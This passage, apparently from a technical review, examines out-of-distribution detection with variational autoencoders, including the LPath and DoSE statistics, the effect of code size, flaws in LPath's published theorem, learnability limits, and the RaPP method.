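| Reconstruction x̂ | (0.8, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) |
| u | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| v | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| w | 0.5 | 1.0 |

For the normal input, the pixel errors are 0.1, −0.2, 0.2 and 0. Their squares add up to 0.09, so u is √0.09 = 0.3. Similarly, v is √(1.44 + 0.25) = 1.3 and w is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

With a decoder variance of 0.01, the normal input has a reconstruction term of −4.5 and a divergence of 2.1, which gives an ELBO of −6.6 (leaving out a constant). The grey input has a reconstruction term of −0.5 and a divergence of 0.4, which gives an ELBO of −0.9. The likelihood therefore ranks the grey input as more normal, for the same reason that simple images in general get high likelihoods. But if most normal inputs have statistics close to 0.3, 1.3 and 0.5, the grey input is unusual in all three,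 because the VAE reconstructs it more accurately than normal inputs and its code is shorter and more spread out than theirs.

### The earlier choice: DoSE

LPath builds on density of states estimation (DoSE), which Morningstar and colleagues published in 2020. DoSE estimates how often each value of a statistic occurs in the training data, and flags inputs whose values are rare. For VAEs it uses five statistics:

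- the cross-entropy between the encoder's distribution q(z | x) and the prior, which is large when the codes fall where the prior is thin
- the entropy of q(z | x), which is large when the encoder is unsure of the code
- the KL divergence between q(z | x) and the prior
- the reconstruction term of the ELBO
- an estimate of the log-likelihood from 16 sampled codes

These overlap a good deal, since the KL divergence is just the cross-entropy minus the entropy. With a standard Gaussian prior, the cross-entropy depends on the code only through v² + w², so it can't distinguish a long, narrow code from a short, wide one. LPath can. On the other hand, w depends mostly on the widest coordinates, while the entropy is sensitive to narrow ones. The spreads (0.1, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same w, about 0.71, but their entropies differ by about 1.3 nats. So neither method's list makes the other's redundant.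 (Morningstar and colleagues' own VAEs had two-dimensional codes and a prior made of 200 Gaussians, so their cross-entropy measured something closer to distance from a set of clusters than to code length.)

The two groups disagree about how much the choice matters. The workshop version of LPath, *Inference, Fast and Slow* (Huang, He and Lui, 2024), describes an ideal amount to record, with enough information to detect OOD inputs but few enough numbers for a classical density estimator to handle. Morningstar and colleagues first tried to pick the best statistic using only normal data. They couldn't separate several of the statistics, so they kept them all and then tested how much useless ones would hurt performance.

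In one test, researchers used a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, with MNIST as OOD data, and added statistics that were pure noise. Adding 10,000 of them lowered the AUROC by only 1%. About 80 deliberately misleading statistics, which gave every OOD image a perfectly typical value, lowered it by the same amount. The researchers concluded that there may be little need to choose statistics carefully.

This conclusion probably doesn't extend to near-OOD data. DoSE's AUROC on this pair was already 0.998 without the noise statistics. Ten thousand noise statistics add a random error of about 70 nats to the score, so most MNIST images must have scored hundreds of nats below the clothing images. Near-OOD images don't have that margin. Suppose three statistics together reach an AUROC of 0.62. If all statistics vary equally and the scores are roughly Gaussian, adding ten useless ones would lower the AUROC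 to about 0.56, halving its advantage over guessing. A builder who expects only far-OOD data can record many statistics, but a short list seems safer for near-OOD data.

### Four kinds of OOD input

Huang and colleagues divide OOD inputs into four cases, based on whether the encoder gives the input a code like those of normal data and whether the decoder reconstructs the input as well as it reconstructs normal data.

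If the code is unlike normal codes and the reconstruction is good, v or w should be unusual, though u is not. If the code is like normal codes and the reconstruction is poor, u should be unusual. We'd expect a poor reconstruction in this case if the decoder's output changes gradually with the code, because the decoder would then return something like a normal image, which is far from the OOD input. If the code is unusual and the reconstruction is poor, any of the statistics could reveal that the input is OOD.

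An OOD input is difficult to detect when it has an ordinary code and a good reconstruction. This requires the decoder to turn two nearby codes into very different images, one normal and one OOD. The LPath theorem limits how often this can occur, under assumptions about the networks' smoothness.

To test the division, they sorted inputs into the four cases and fitted COPOD to different statistics. The AUROCs, apparently for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, were:

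| Code | Reconstruction | Expected to work | u alone | v alone | ELBO alone | u, v and w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Good | Nothing reliably | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Unusual | Good | v or w | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary | Poor | u | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unusual | Poor | Any | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The combination does well everywhere, but the single statistics don't fit the explanation. Code length has its lowest AUROC (0.74) on inputs that supposedly have unusual codes and good reconstructions, though it should work best there. Its AUROC is much higher (0.93) on inputs that supposedly have ordinary codes. Reconstruction error reaches 0.93 and 0.98 even on inputs that the VAE supposedly reconstructs well.

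The paper's choice of boundaries may explain this. It used the peaks of the normal and OOD distributions of u and v to decide where the two overlap, so an input could count as overlapping and still be fairly unusual. The paper acknowledges that a stricter definition would make the hardest case harder. The 0.99 in the top row is therefore not evidence that LPath can detect OOD inputs whose codes and reconstruction errors are typical of normal data. If all three statistics were distributed the same way for OOD inputs as for normal data, no detector that used only those statistics could do better than guessing.

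### What each statistic adds

For the VAE trained on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues also report AUROCs for every combination of the three statistics:

| Statistics | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Mirrored left to right | Flipped top to bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| v | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| w | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| v and w | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| u and v | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
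| u and w | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| u, v and w | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

On SVHN, each statistic works well on its own. Adding w to v doesn't help, but adding either v or w to u helps a little. This fits the idea that the encoder and decoder carry different information, while the code's mean and spread carry much the same information.

The latent path adds little on near-OOD data. The raw ELBO scores 0.54 against CIFAR-100, 0.50 against mirrored images and 0.56 against images flipped top to bottom. Using all three statistics together improves these scores by 0.03 to 0.08. The best result, 0.62 against CIFAR-100, is still not far above guessing.

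Another change accounts for part of the gain on SVHN. A single length can hide how a vector's entries are distributed. Pixel errors of (0.3, 0, 0, 0) and (0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) both have an ordinary length of 0.3, although one is a single bad pixel and the other is a slight error everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore replace each length with two numbers from the general family of norms

‖e‖ₚ = (Σⱼ |eⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

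where p = 2 gives the ordinary length. A small p makes the norm depend on how many entries differ noticeably from zero, and a large p makes it depend on the few largest entries. With p = 1, the two examples above give 0.3 and 0.6. In the limit of very large p, they give 0.3 and 0.15.

Using the pair of norms instead of the ordinary length raised LPath's AUROC from 0.96 to 0.99 against SVHN and from 0.60 to 0.62 against CIFAR-100, but made no difference on the flipped images. With ordinary lengths, all three statistics together reach 0.96 on SVHN, the same as u alone in the previous table. Huang and colleagues don't say which norms they used for the single statistics. If they used ordinary lengths, combining the statistics added nothing on SVHN, and the whole improvement over u alone came from the pair of norms.

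Differences this small are uncertain anyway. For their main results, which include the bottom row of the table, Huang and colleagues trained VAEs with many code sizes and several objectives, then reported the best AUROC on the test data. Someone building a detector without OOD examples couldn't choose a model this way.

### How much of the gain comes from the path

For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the raw ELBO has an AUROC of 0.08 and LPath reaches 0.99. But LPath differs from the raw ELBO in two ways. It uses statistics from inside the VAE, and it flags unusually high or low values, whereas the raw ELBO flags only low likelihoods.

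The ELBO column in the four-case table separates these effects because Huang and colleagues fitted COPOD to the ELBO alone, which gave AUROCs from 0.83 to 1.00. If the overall figure lies in the same range, flagging both high and low ELBOs accounts for at least 0.75 of the total gain of 0.91, or about four fifths, and the path contributes at most 0.16. Much of the apparent benefit of looking inside the VAE therefore comes from treating suspiciously high likelihoods as abnormal, as the typicality test already does.

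Morningstar and colleagues' comparison is better controlled because they ran all the methods on the same models. For Glow, DoSE uses the log-likelihood and its two components, the log-density of the noise vector and the log of the volume change. The table's two-sided column shows the typicality test applied to single images.

| Model, training data → OOD data | Likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | DoSE |
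|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 |
| Glow, CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.998 |
| VAE, MNIST → mirrored MNIST | 0.839 | 0.776 | 0.760 |

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the two-sided test again provides nearly nine tenths of the improvement. The path makes more of a difference for the Glow model trained on CelebA, because the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR-10 images overlap. When Morningstar and colleagues plotted the two components of the likelihood against each other, the CIFAR-10 images were clearly displaced from the faces, but almost exactly along a line of constant likelihood, so the displacement disappeared when the components were added.

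Using internal statistics can also make detection worse. On mirrored digits, the plain likelihood worked best, and both alternatives were less accurate because they flagged inputs with unusually high likelihoods.

The latent path is most useful when the likelihoods of normal and OOD data overlap. If the OOD likelihoods are merely too high, correcting the likelihood may be enough, as in *Robust Outlier Detection by De-Biasing VAE Likelihoods* (2022).

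### How large the code should be

The size of the code affects all these statistics, and the encoder and decoder have conflicting size requirements. Huang and colleagues argue that a large code is better for the encoder. Compressing 3,072 pixel values into a few coordinates can force very different images to share a code, and then v and w can't separate them.

For the decoder, they recommend a small code. If changing any code coordinate by one unit changes each pixel value by at most C, then moving the code by a distance δ changes the whole image by at most Cδ√(mn), where m is the size of the code and n is the number of pixel values. A smaller m lowers this limit, so an OOD input with an ordinary code should get a reconstruction that resembles normal data, which gives the input a large u. However, this is only an upper limit, and a decoder that has to produce all its variety from one or two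 coordinates may well need a larger C.

They solve this by training two VAEs. They take u from a small one, with 1, 2 or 5 code dimensions, and v and w from a large one, with 3,096, 5,000 or 10,000. Both would be poor generative models, but their flaws are meant to help detection. The small one can't reconstruct many of its training images, and the large one may overfit.

In the main comparison, the two-VAE version beat the single VAE on five of 13 dataset pairs, lost on five and tied on three. Both averaged an AUROC of 0.76. The two-VAE version's largest gain was on mirrored MNIST digits (0.77 against 0.65), but it lost nearly as much on digits flipped top to bottom (0.78 against 0.87). On this evidence, a second VAE isn't worth the extra training unless the builder has reason to expect OOD data on which it helps.

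Results for v alone at different code sizes are more erratic:

| Code dimensions | AUROC of v |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 |
| 3,096 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 0.59 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that shrinking the code doesn't improve detection. Detection doesn't improve steadily with larger codes either, and no score in this table comes close to the 0.94 that v reached in the ablation. This is probably because the table's scoring rule counts longer codes as more abnormal, while COPOD flags both unusually short and unusually long ones. If so, 0.22 at 100 dimensions is about as informative as 0.76 at 3,096, because the OOD codes were mostly too short in the first VAE and mostly too long in the second. A builder can't know in advance which way the length will shift, so v needs a two-sided test.

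Other groups have also found that a larger code can make detection worse. *Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics* (2025) compared codes of 4, 8 and 12 dimensions on particle-collision data, training five models of each size. With an ordinary autoencoder, reconstruction improved as the code grew, but detection generally got worse and varied more between training runs. The paper's explanation is that a large code lets the autoencoder partly reconstruct events unlike any in its training data. Autoencoders made of spiking neurons, which communicate in pulses, did better with larger codes.

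Combining several statistics may make the code size less important. Morningstar and colleagues used two-dimensional codes for their main experiments but also tried larger ones. With the larger codes, the results of DoSE, their method for combining statistics, stayed similar, while likelihood-based methods became substantially worse.

A hierarchical VAE has several layers of codes, so its designer must also decide how to divide a fixed number of dimensions among them. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, give each layer a fixed fraction r of the dimensions in the layer below. With 224 dimensions and three layers, r = 0.5 gives layers of 128, 64 and 32, and r = 0.1 gives 202, 20 and 2. Reconstructions from the two-dimensional top layer were almost uninformative.

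They prove that a best value of r exists, given some assumptions about how a layer's size affects detection. But they don't have a formula for that effect, so a builder has to try several values. In their experiments, the best value for a given training set worked across different OOD sets, so the search would be practical for someone with at least one realistic OOD set to tune on.

### Why good reconstruction can mean poor detection

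Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating the Reconstruction-Detection Trade-Off in VAE-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that choosing the VAE that best reconstructs held-out normal data can select a bad detector. This is the natural way to choose a VAE without OOD examples. The researchers trained VAEs on 545 brain scans of healthy people and tested them on scans with simulated signs of Alzheimer's disease. The scans were PET images, which show how much glucose the brain tissue uses. Because the researchers added the abnormalities themselves, they knew exactly which voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a detector should mark.

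They varied the size of the code and a weight β on the KL term, where a higher β forces the codes closer to the prior. VAEs with large codes and a small β reconstructed healthy scans best and located abnormalities worst. With 64-dimensional codes, raising β from 1 to 50 increased the average squared error on healthy scans by about a tenth, but it also raised the average precision for marking abnormal voxels from 48% to 56%. Choosing β by reconstruction error would have selected β = 1, which gave the worst detector of the group.

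Two changes to training reduced the conflict. The first varies β in cycles, starting each cycle at zero so that the VAE learns to reconstruct, then raising β to regularize the codes. With a maximum of 30, this gave lower error on healthy scans and higher average precision than a constant β of 30. The second, the Sparse VAE, makes the spread of each code coordinate proportional to its mean and discourages the decoder from using unnecessary coordinates. It also reached 56%, with less variation between training runs.

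The Sparse VAE would be an odd choice for LPath because its spreads are fixed multiples of its means. That makes w a weighted version of v, so w should add less new information.

Senellart and colleagues' explanation of their results conflicts more deeply with LPath. They trained their baseline VAE with 30 random seeds and measured the distance between the codes of healthy and abnormal scans. The VAEs with the smallest distance detected abnormalities best. To locate an abnormality, the VAE should give the scan an ordinary code and decode it to a healthy-looking brain, which leaves the abnormality visible in the difference. In LPath's terms, they want an ordinary code and a poor reconstruction, so that u alone reveals the abnormality, whereas a detector that also relies on v needs the codes to differ.

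A builder should decide which statistics to record before tuning the VAE. A tightly constrained code and a map of the reconstruction error look best for marking the abnormal part of an image, but their advantage for flagging whole images is unproven. When Senellart and colleagues used the average size of the reconstruction error to distinguish 50 real Alzheimer's patients from 50 healthy people, all their models had AUROCs between 0.806 and 0.81.

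### Recording the direction of the code

The length of a code doesn't capture its direction, which holds nearly all the information in a high-dimensional code. Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) argue in *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* that this makes length a poor statistic. Samples from a standard Gaussian lie in a thin shell, and the standard deviation of their lengths stays at about 0.7 as the number of dimensions grows. In their view, this gives the abnormality scores short tails and makes anomalies harder to separate.

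When the codes of normal inputs all have nearly the same length, even a small departure from it stands out. But length doesn't help if the encoder gives OOD inputs codes of the same length. The detector then has to use direction, which is also difficult with a standard VAE. When the number of dimensions n is large, two random codes are almost perpendicular, so they lie about √(2n) apart. With 200 dimensions, nearly every pair is about 20 apart, and an OOD code may be hardly further from the normal codes than they are from each other.

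Ascarate and colleagues change the training to avoid this. They describe each code by its length and n − 1 angles, then add penalties that push the lengths towards √n and the angles towards zero. The codes of normal inputs then gather in a small region around one pole of the sphere. The detector's score is the average distance from an input's code to the three nearest training codes. LPath's v would be nearly useless in such a VAE, because training pushes all codes towards the same length.

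They tested the method on images from a Mars rover's camera, with unusual terrain as the anomalies, and on galaxies that volunteers had labelled as odd. The AUROCs were:

| Detector | Mars images | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, raw pixels | 0.669 | 0.740 |
| Reconstruction error, standard VAE | 0.653 | 0.730 |
| Nearest neighbours, standard VAE codes | 0.664 | 0.741 |
| Nearest neighbours, one angle compressed | 0.712 | 0.773 |
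| Nearest neighbours, all angles compressed | 0.764 | 0.789 |

The standard VAE's codes were no better than raw pixels, so moving a detector into the latent space gained nothing here. But *Hunting for "Oddballs" with Machine Learning* (2026) looked for planets with unusual atmospheres, using the spectrum of starlight that passes through them, and found that every detector tested worked better on an autoencoder's codes than on the spectra.

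Compressing the angles helped on both image sets, though less for galaxies than the AUROC indicates. With a threshold that accepts 95% of normal galaxies, the compressed VAE missed 80% of the odd ones, compared with 77% for the standard VAE and 72% for a plain autoencoder. A follow-up paper, *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure* (2026), attributes the improvement to the geometry of the codes rather than to any special anomaly classifier. It relies on the same Mars results, so it isn't independent confirmation.

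Ascarate and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.895 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, far above LPath's 0.62, but they used the training images' class labels to give each class its own cluster, which an unsupervised detector can't do. Computing the angles makes each training epoch take about 32% longer with a 200-dimensional code. The detector also has to store the training codes and search them for every new input, which LPath avoids by recording only lengths.

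## What the mathematical guarantees cover

LPath comes with a theorem about when it works. Huang and colleagues argue that a proof is especially valuable for OOD detection because no experiment can sample the OOD data that a detector will later receive. They suggest that theirs may be the first for the unsupervised case. The idea behind the theorem is sound and takes a few lines to derive, but the published statement is stronger than the idea supports. The theorem also concerns distances between codes, whereas LPath records only their lengths.

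### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 3.8 compares a normal input x with an OOD input y. Normal and OOD data often overlap slightly, so the smallest distance between them can be zero. The theorem therefore discards a share ε₁ of the normal data and ε₂ of the OOD data, chosen so that every remaining normal input is at least a distance m_inter from every remaining OOD input. For example, two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means −6 and 6 overlap everywhere, but discarding the 0.3% of each that lies more than 3 from its mean leaves a gap of 6. Uniform distributions on [0, 1] and [0.75, 1.75] are harder to separate, because a gap of 0.25 requires discarding a quarter of each.

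The largest reconstruction error on any normal input is m_intra, and the theorem requires m_inter to be more than twice as large.

The other two assumptions concern the networks. A decoder is Lipschitz with constant L if moving the code by a distance δ never moves the output by more than Lδ. An encoder is co-Lipschitz with constants K and k if two inputs whose codes are a distance g apart are at most Kg + k apart (up to a factor of 2 in K, depending on the definition). Such an encoder can't give almost the same code to very different inputs.

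The theorem requires the encoder to be co-Lipschitz, or the decoder to be Lipschitz with L no larger than K. It then states that, with probability at least 1 − (ε₁ + ε₂) over the choice of x and y, at least one of two things is true. Either the codes differ in both mean and spread,

‖μ(x) − μ(y)‖ ≥ (m_inter − k) / K  and  ‖σ(x) − σ(y)‖ ≥ (m_inter − k) / K

or the VAE reconstructs the OOD input badly:

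‖y − ŷ‖ ≥ (1 − L/2K) m_inter − m_intra + kL/2K

The probability is at least 99.4% for the Gaussians above, only 50% for the overlapping uniforms, and zero for identical distributions, as it should be.

### The core of the proof

Suppose the code of y lies within δ of the code of x. The decoder then returns reconstructions x̂ and ŷ that are at most Lδ apart. By the triangle inequality, going from x to y by way of the two reconstructions can't be shorter than going directly:

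‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖x − x̂‖ + ‖x̂ − ŷ‖ + ‖ŷ − y‖

The left side is at least m_inter. On the right, the first term is at most m_intra and the second at most Lδ. Therefore

‖y − ŷ‖ ≥ m_inter − m_intra − Lδ

With m_inter = 10, m_intra = 1, L = 4 and δ = 1, the OOD input's reconstruction error is at least 10 − 1 − 4 = 5, while no normal input has an error above 1.

The bound stays above m_intra as long as δ is less than (m_inter − 2m_intra) / L, which is 2 in this example. So every OOD input left after trimming either has a larger reconstruction error than any normal input, or has a code at least 2 away from the code of every remaining normal input. This holds for any encoder.

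### Gaps in the published version

According to the published theorem, the means and the spreads both differ by at least (m_inter − k)/K. The proof establishes this bound only for the vector that combines them. If the combined vectors are 5 apart, for example, the means could be 5 apart and the spreads identical. The correct conclusion is that at least one of the two differs by at least (m_inter − k)/(√2 K), which is about 3.5 in this example.

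The reconstruction bound has a more serious problem. If the encoder isn't co-Lipschitz, at least one pair of inputs must violate the condition. The proof derives the bound for such a pair, then applies it to nearly all pairs. The proof also leaves out codes that are moderately close, because the first bound requires a gap between codes of at least (m_inter − k)/K, while the proof of the second covers only gaps about half that size or smaller.

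A one-dimensional example shows that this makes the theorem false as stated. Let every normal input be 0 and every OOD input be 10. The encoder multiplies its input by 0.15 and gives every input the same spread, and the decoder turns a code z into 1 + 4z. Then m_inter = 10, m_intra = 1 and L = 4, and we can choose K = 5 and k = 0. By the theorem, the codes should differ by at least 2 or the reconstruction error should be at least 5. But the codes are 0 and 1.5, and the decoder reconstructs 10 as 7, an error of 3, so neither condition holds. The simpler result from the triangle inequality still holds here, since an error of 3 is well above the normal error of 1.

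### Whether anyone can measure the constants

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that K, k and L are hard to check and that it is unclear how to enforce them during training. They compare this to optimization theory, where convergence proofs also rely on unknown Lipschitz constants. But someone building a detector without OOD data has no check similar to watching the training loss fall during optimization.

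The only general limit they give for the decoder's L is C√(mn), which is the basis for their advice to keep the code small. For a 100-dimensional code and 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, each changing by at most C = 0.1 per unit of any code coordinate, the limit is about 55. That is also the distance between a completely black image and a completely white one, so for a code change of one unit or more, the limit allows any change in the image. The true L may be far smaller, but this formula can't be used to show that.

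For the encoder, the paper suggests perturbing an input and finding the smallest resulting change in the code, using methods from research on adversarial examples, but it leaves this to future work. The test would also have to include OOD inputs, because the condition has to hold between normal and OOD data.

The two margins are no easier to determine. Because m_intra is the maximum error over all normal inputs, the largest error in a held-out sample gives only a lower bound. One badly reconstructed normal image could make m_intra too large for the theorem to apply. A builder could trim such images too, but the guarantee would then hold with lower probability. The other margin, m_inter, depends on the OOD distribution, which is unknown. The theorem therefore helps explain what could make detection fail, but a builder can't use it to certify a particular detector.

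### Codes smaller than the input

Most autoencoders have a code much smaller than the input, which conflicts with the encoder condition. Huang and colleagues prove a lemma that some continuous maps to fewer dimensions violate the condition for every K and k. The paper they cite, *On fiber diameters of continuous maps* (Landweber, Lazar and Patel, 2015), proves the stronger result that every continuous map to fewer dimensions gives the same output to points arbitrarily far apart.

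The proof uses the Borsuk–Ulam theorem. Any continuous map that assigns m numbers to each point on the surface of a ball in m + 1 dimensions assigns the same numbers to some pair of opposite points. An input space with more than m dimensions contains such balls of any radius M, so some two inputs 2M apart get the same m numbers. Standard neural encoders are continuous, so one with fewer outputs than inputs can't be co-Lipschitz on the whole input space.

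Real pixel values are bounded, which limits how far apart two inputs with the same output can be. Landweber and colleagues note that when every input value lies between 0 and 1, some two inputs at least 1 apart must still share an output. The same argument gives a larger distance for a small code. A VAE with a 100-dimensional code outputs 200 numbers, counting means and spreads. If 201 blocks of 15 pixel values each can vary, with all the values in a block changing together, the resulting images include the surface of a 201-dimensional ball with diameter √15. Two images about 3.9 apart must therefore have identical means and spreads, which is the distance between two copies of an image that differ by 7% of the full brightness range at every pixel value.

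The constant k must therefore be at least 3.9 for the condition to hold for all images, which makes the bound on code distance trivial for any OOD data with a margin below 3.9. The proof uses the condition only between normal and OOD inputs, and the block images might be neither, so the condition might still hold where the proof needs it. But checking this would again require knowing the OOD data.

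Huang and colleagues tried codes with more dimensions than the image has pixel values. Codes this large remove the topological obstacle, but they do not ensure that the condition holds. An encoder that gave every image the same code, for example, would violate the condition whatever the size of the code.

### From code distance to code length

Even a correct bound on code distance wouldn't directly cover v, the length of the code mean. Huang and colleagues try to make this connection in Proposition B.16. They assume that the codes of normal inputs have lengths close to some r₀, within a tolerance η, with high probability. They then conclude that an OOD code must have an unusual length:

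| ‖μ(y)‖ − r₀ | ≥ (m_inter − k)/K − η

Codes that differ only in direction contradict this. Suppose a normal input has the code (10, 0) and an OOD input has the code (0, 10). The codes are 14.1 apart, but with r₀ = 10 the left side of the inequality is zero, however far apart the inputs are.

The error is in a step that replaces the normal code with the point on the sphere of radius r₀ closest to the OOD code. The assumption puts the normal code near the sphere, but not necessarily near that point.

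The gap would close if normal codes filled the sphere, so that every point on it had a normal code within some small distance η. An OOD code at least D from every normal code would then lie at least D − η off the sphere and could be detected by its length. This is easy to arrange in two dimensions, where 63 evenly spaced codes put every point of a circle of radius 10 within about 0.5 of a code. In 100 dimensions, a standard bound on the area of spherical caps shows that covering a sphere of radius 10 to within a distance of 5 takes more than 10³⁰ codes. The distribution of normal codes might still fill the sphere, and the KL term does push it towards a Gaussian that would, but a training set of 50,000 images could never confirm this.

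The AUROC of 0.94 that v reached on SVHN is therefore an experimental finding about those images and that VAE. The theorem doesn't explain it, and OOD data whose codes differ only in direction could give a very different result. The same objection applies to w. Only u has a direct guarantee, because it is the reconstruction error in the bound.

### Sufficient statistics and model checking

Huang and colleagues also justify LPath's statistics on the grounds that they are sufficient, but statistics that are sufficient for a model's parameters can miss evidence that the model itself is wrong. For example, suppose 20 coin flips give ten heads followed by ten tails. The number of heads is sufficient for the coin's bias, and ten out of 20 looks ordinary. If the flips were independent, though, all 184,756 orders with ten heads would be equally likely, and only two of them consist of one block of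 heads and one block of tails. The order is therefore strong evidence that the model is wrong, but the number of heads doesn't reflect the order.

*Post-reduction inference for confidence sets of models* (2025) describes model checking as using the sufficient statistic to estimate the parameters and the rest of the data to test the model. *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013) points out that most model checks rely on other statistics, such as residuals, and argues that the sufficiency principle doesn't apply while the model is in doubt.

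LPath's u is a residual that measures the difference between the input and its reconstruction, so computing it requires the input as well as the code and the reconstruction. On SVHN it was the best of the three statistics, which fits the practice of model checking better than the sufficiency argument.

Co-sufficient sampling is a formal statistical version of such checks. It generates artificial datasets with the same sufficient statistic as the real one, then checks whether the real data are unusual among them in any way. A rough equivalent for a VAE would be to draw many images from the decoder at the input's code and compare the input with them. However, *Testing goodness-of-fit and conditional independence with approximate co-sufficient sampling* (2020) notes that the exact method has no power even for logistic regression, because the sufficient statistic is too detailed to leave anything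 to test. *Conditioning on posterior samples for flexible frequentist goodness-of-fit testing* (Bhaduri, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by conditioning on samples of plausible parameter values instead.

A narrower version of the sufficiency claim is correct. The encoder's distribution over codes depends on the input only through μ and σ, so once these are known, the hidden activations don't help predict the code. But the detector has to predict whether the input is normal or OOD. *Group Invariance and Computational Sufficiency* (2018) shows that a statistic is sufficient for a family of distributions exactly when the likelihood ratios between them can be computed from it. For detection, the family must include both the normal and OOD distributions. LPath's statistics would be sufficient only if they determined the ratio of those two densities, and nothing in the VAE's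 training ensures that.

Taking lengths loses even more information. Huang and colleagues cite the data processing inequality, by which no calculation on a statistic can add information, to show that v is at least as informative as its distance from r₀. By the same inequality, the full code is at least as informative as v. It can be much more informative, because different codes such as (10, 0) and (0, 10) can have the same length.

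Minimality, which LPath treats as an advantage, can also be a weakness. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that a minimal representation for a training task contains no information about features independent of that task, so a detector that uses only this representation must fail when OOD inputs differ only in those features. In one of their examples, a network trained on faces without labels had to detect unfamiliar facial expressions, but its features depended only weakly on the eyebrows and mouth.

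A VAE is trained to reproduce the whole image, so few visible features are completely irrelevant to that task. The reconstruction can also be compared with the original, so a feature missing from the code may still affect u. Yang and colleagues' result is therefore a greater concern for v and w, which depend only on the code.

### What any detector can learn

Some limits apply to every detector trained only on normal data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues extend their 2022 paper on when more training data is certain to help. They call detection learnable for a class of problems if some algorithm approaches the best achievable result as its training set grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of normal and OOD distributions in the class.

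If the class includes all pairs of in-distribution and OOD distributions, detection isn't learnable for any non-trivial set of detectors. The main obstacle is overlap between the two distributions, because the best decision in the overlapping region depends on OOD data that is unavailable during training. Fang and colleagues prove this both for the error rate at a fixed threshold and for AUROC, so choosing a better threshold doesn't help.

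Ruling out overlap isn't enough. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different ways a set of rules can divide up data. A finite VC dimension guarantees learnability in ordinary classification, but Fang and colleagues show that in OOD detection it leads to failure under mild conditions, unless the number of possible inputs is small. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible 32 × 32 colour images with 256 levels per value, far too many for this exception to help. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere.

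More positive results require restrictions on the OOD data. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study the case where a gap of known size τ separates normal from OOD data, much like m_inter with no trimming. A simple detector accepts any input within τ of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false positive rate falls towards zero as the training set grows. If the normal data also lie in a region of known, limited size, the same number of training examples is enough for every distribution in the class. Pixel values meet this condition, but that number can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data.

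This suggests that a VAE could help a provable detector by giving it a space with fewer dimensions to cover. The detector could accept only inputs whose reconstruction error is at most m_intra and whose code lies within (m_inter − 2m_intra)/L of a training code. By the triangle inequality above, it would then never accept an OOD input when a full gap separates the data.

The detector's false positives depend on how well the training codes cover the codes of normal inputs. In the running example, the allowed distance is 2. If the code means were spread like a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, the nearest of 50,000 training codes would typically be about 10 away from a normal input's code, and the detector would flag almost every normal input. A two-dimensional code would be easy to cover, but it would reconstruct normal images less accurately, and the guarantee disappears once m_intra reaches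 half of m_inter. LPath avoids storing and searching the training codes by recording their lengths, but it has no guarantee for OOD inputs that the VAE reconstructs well.

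## Comparing an input with its reconstruction at every hidden layer

Of LPath's statistics, only reconstruction error has a direct guarantee. Many detectors use it alone, including the typical ones in *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026). It compares the input with its reconstruction only pixel by pixel (or sensor by sensor). *RaPP* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2020), short for "reconstruction along projection pathway", extends the comparison to the encoder's hidden layers.

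### The second pass through the encoder

RaPP works on an autoencoder that has already been through ordinary training, and costs one extra pass through the encoder:

1. Feed the input x through the encoder and record the activations h₁, h₂, …, h_ℓ of its ℓ layers. The last of these is the code.
2. Decode the code to get the reconstruction x̂.
3. Feed x̂ through the same encoder and record the activations ĥ₁, ĥ₂, …, ĥ_ℓ.
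4. Compare hᵢ with ĥᵢ at every layer.

Comparing each encoder layer directly with the decoder layer of the same size fails because ordinary training doesn't make the two layers correspond, according to the team's patent, *Novelty Detection Using Deep Learning Neural Network* (Yoon, Shim and colleagues, 2022). Suppose a hidden unit in the decoder outputs 2 and the next layer multiplies it by 3. In another decoder, the unit could output 20 and the next layer could multiply it by 0.3. Both decoders produce the same reconstruction, but their hidden layers differ from the encoder's by quite different amounts.

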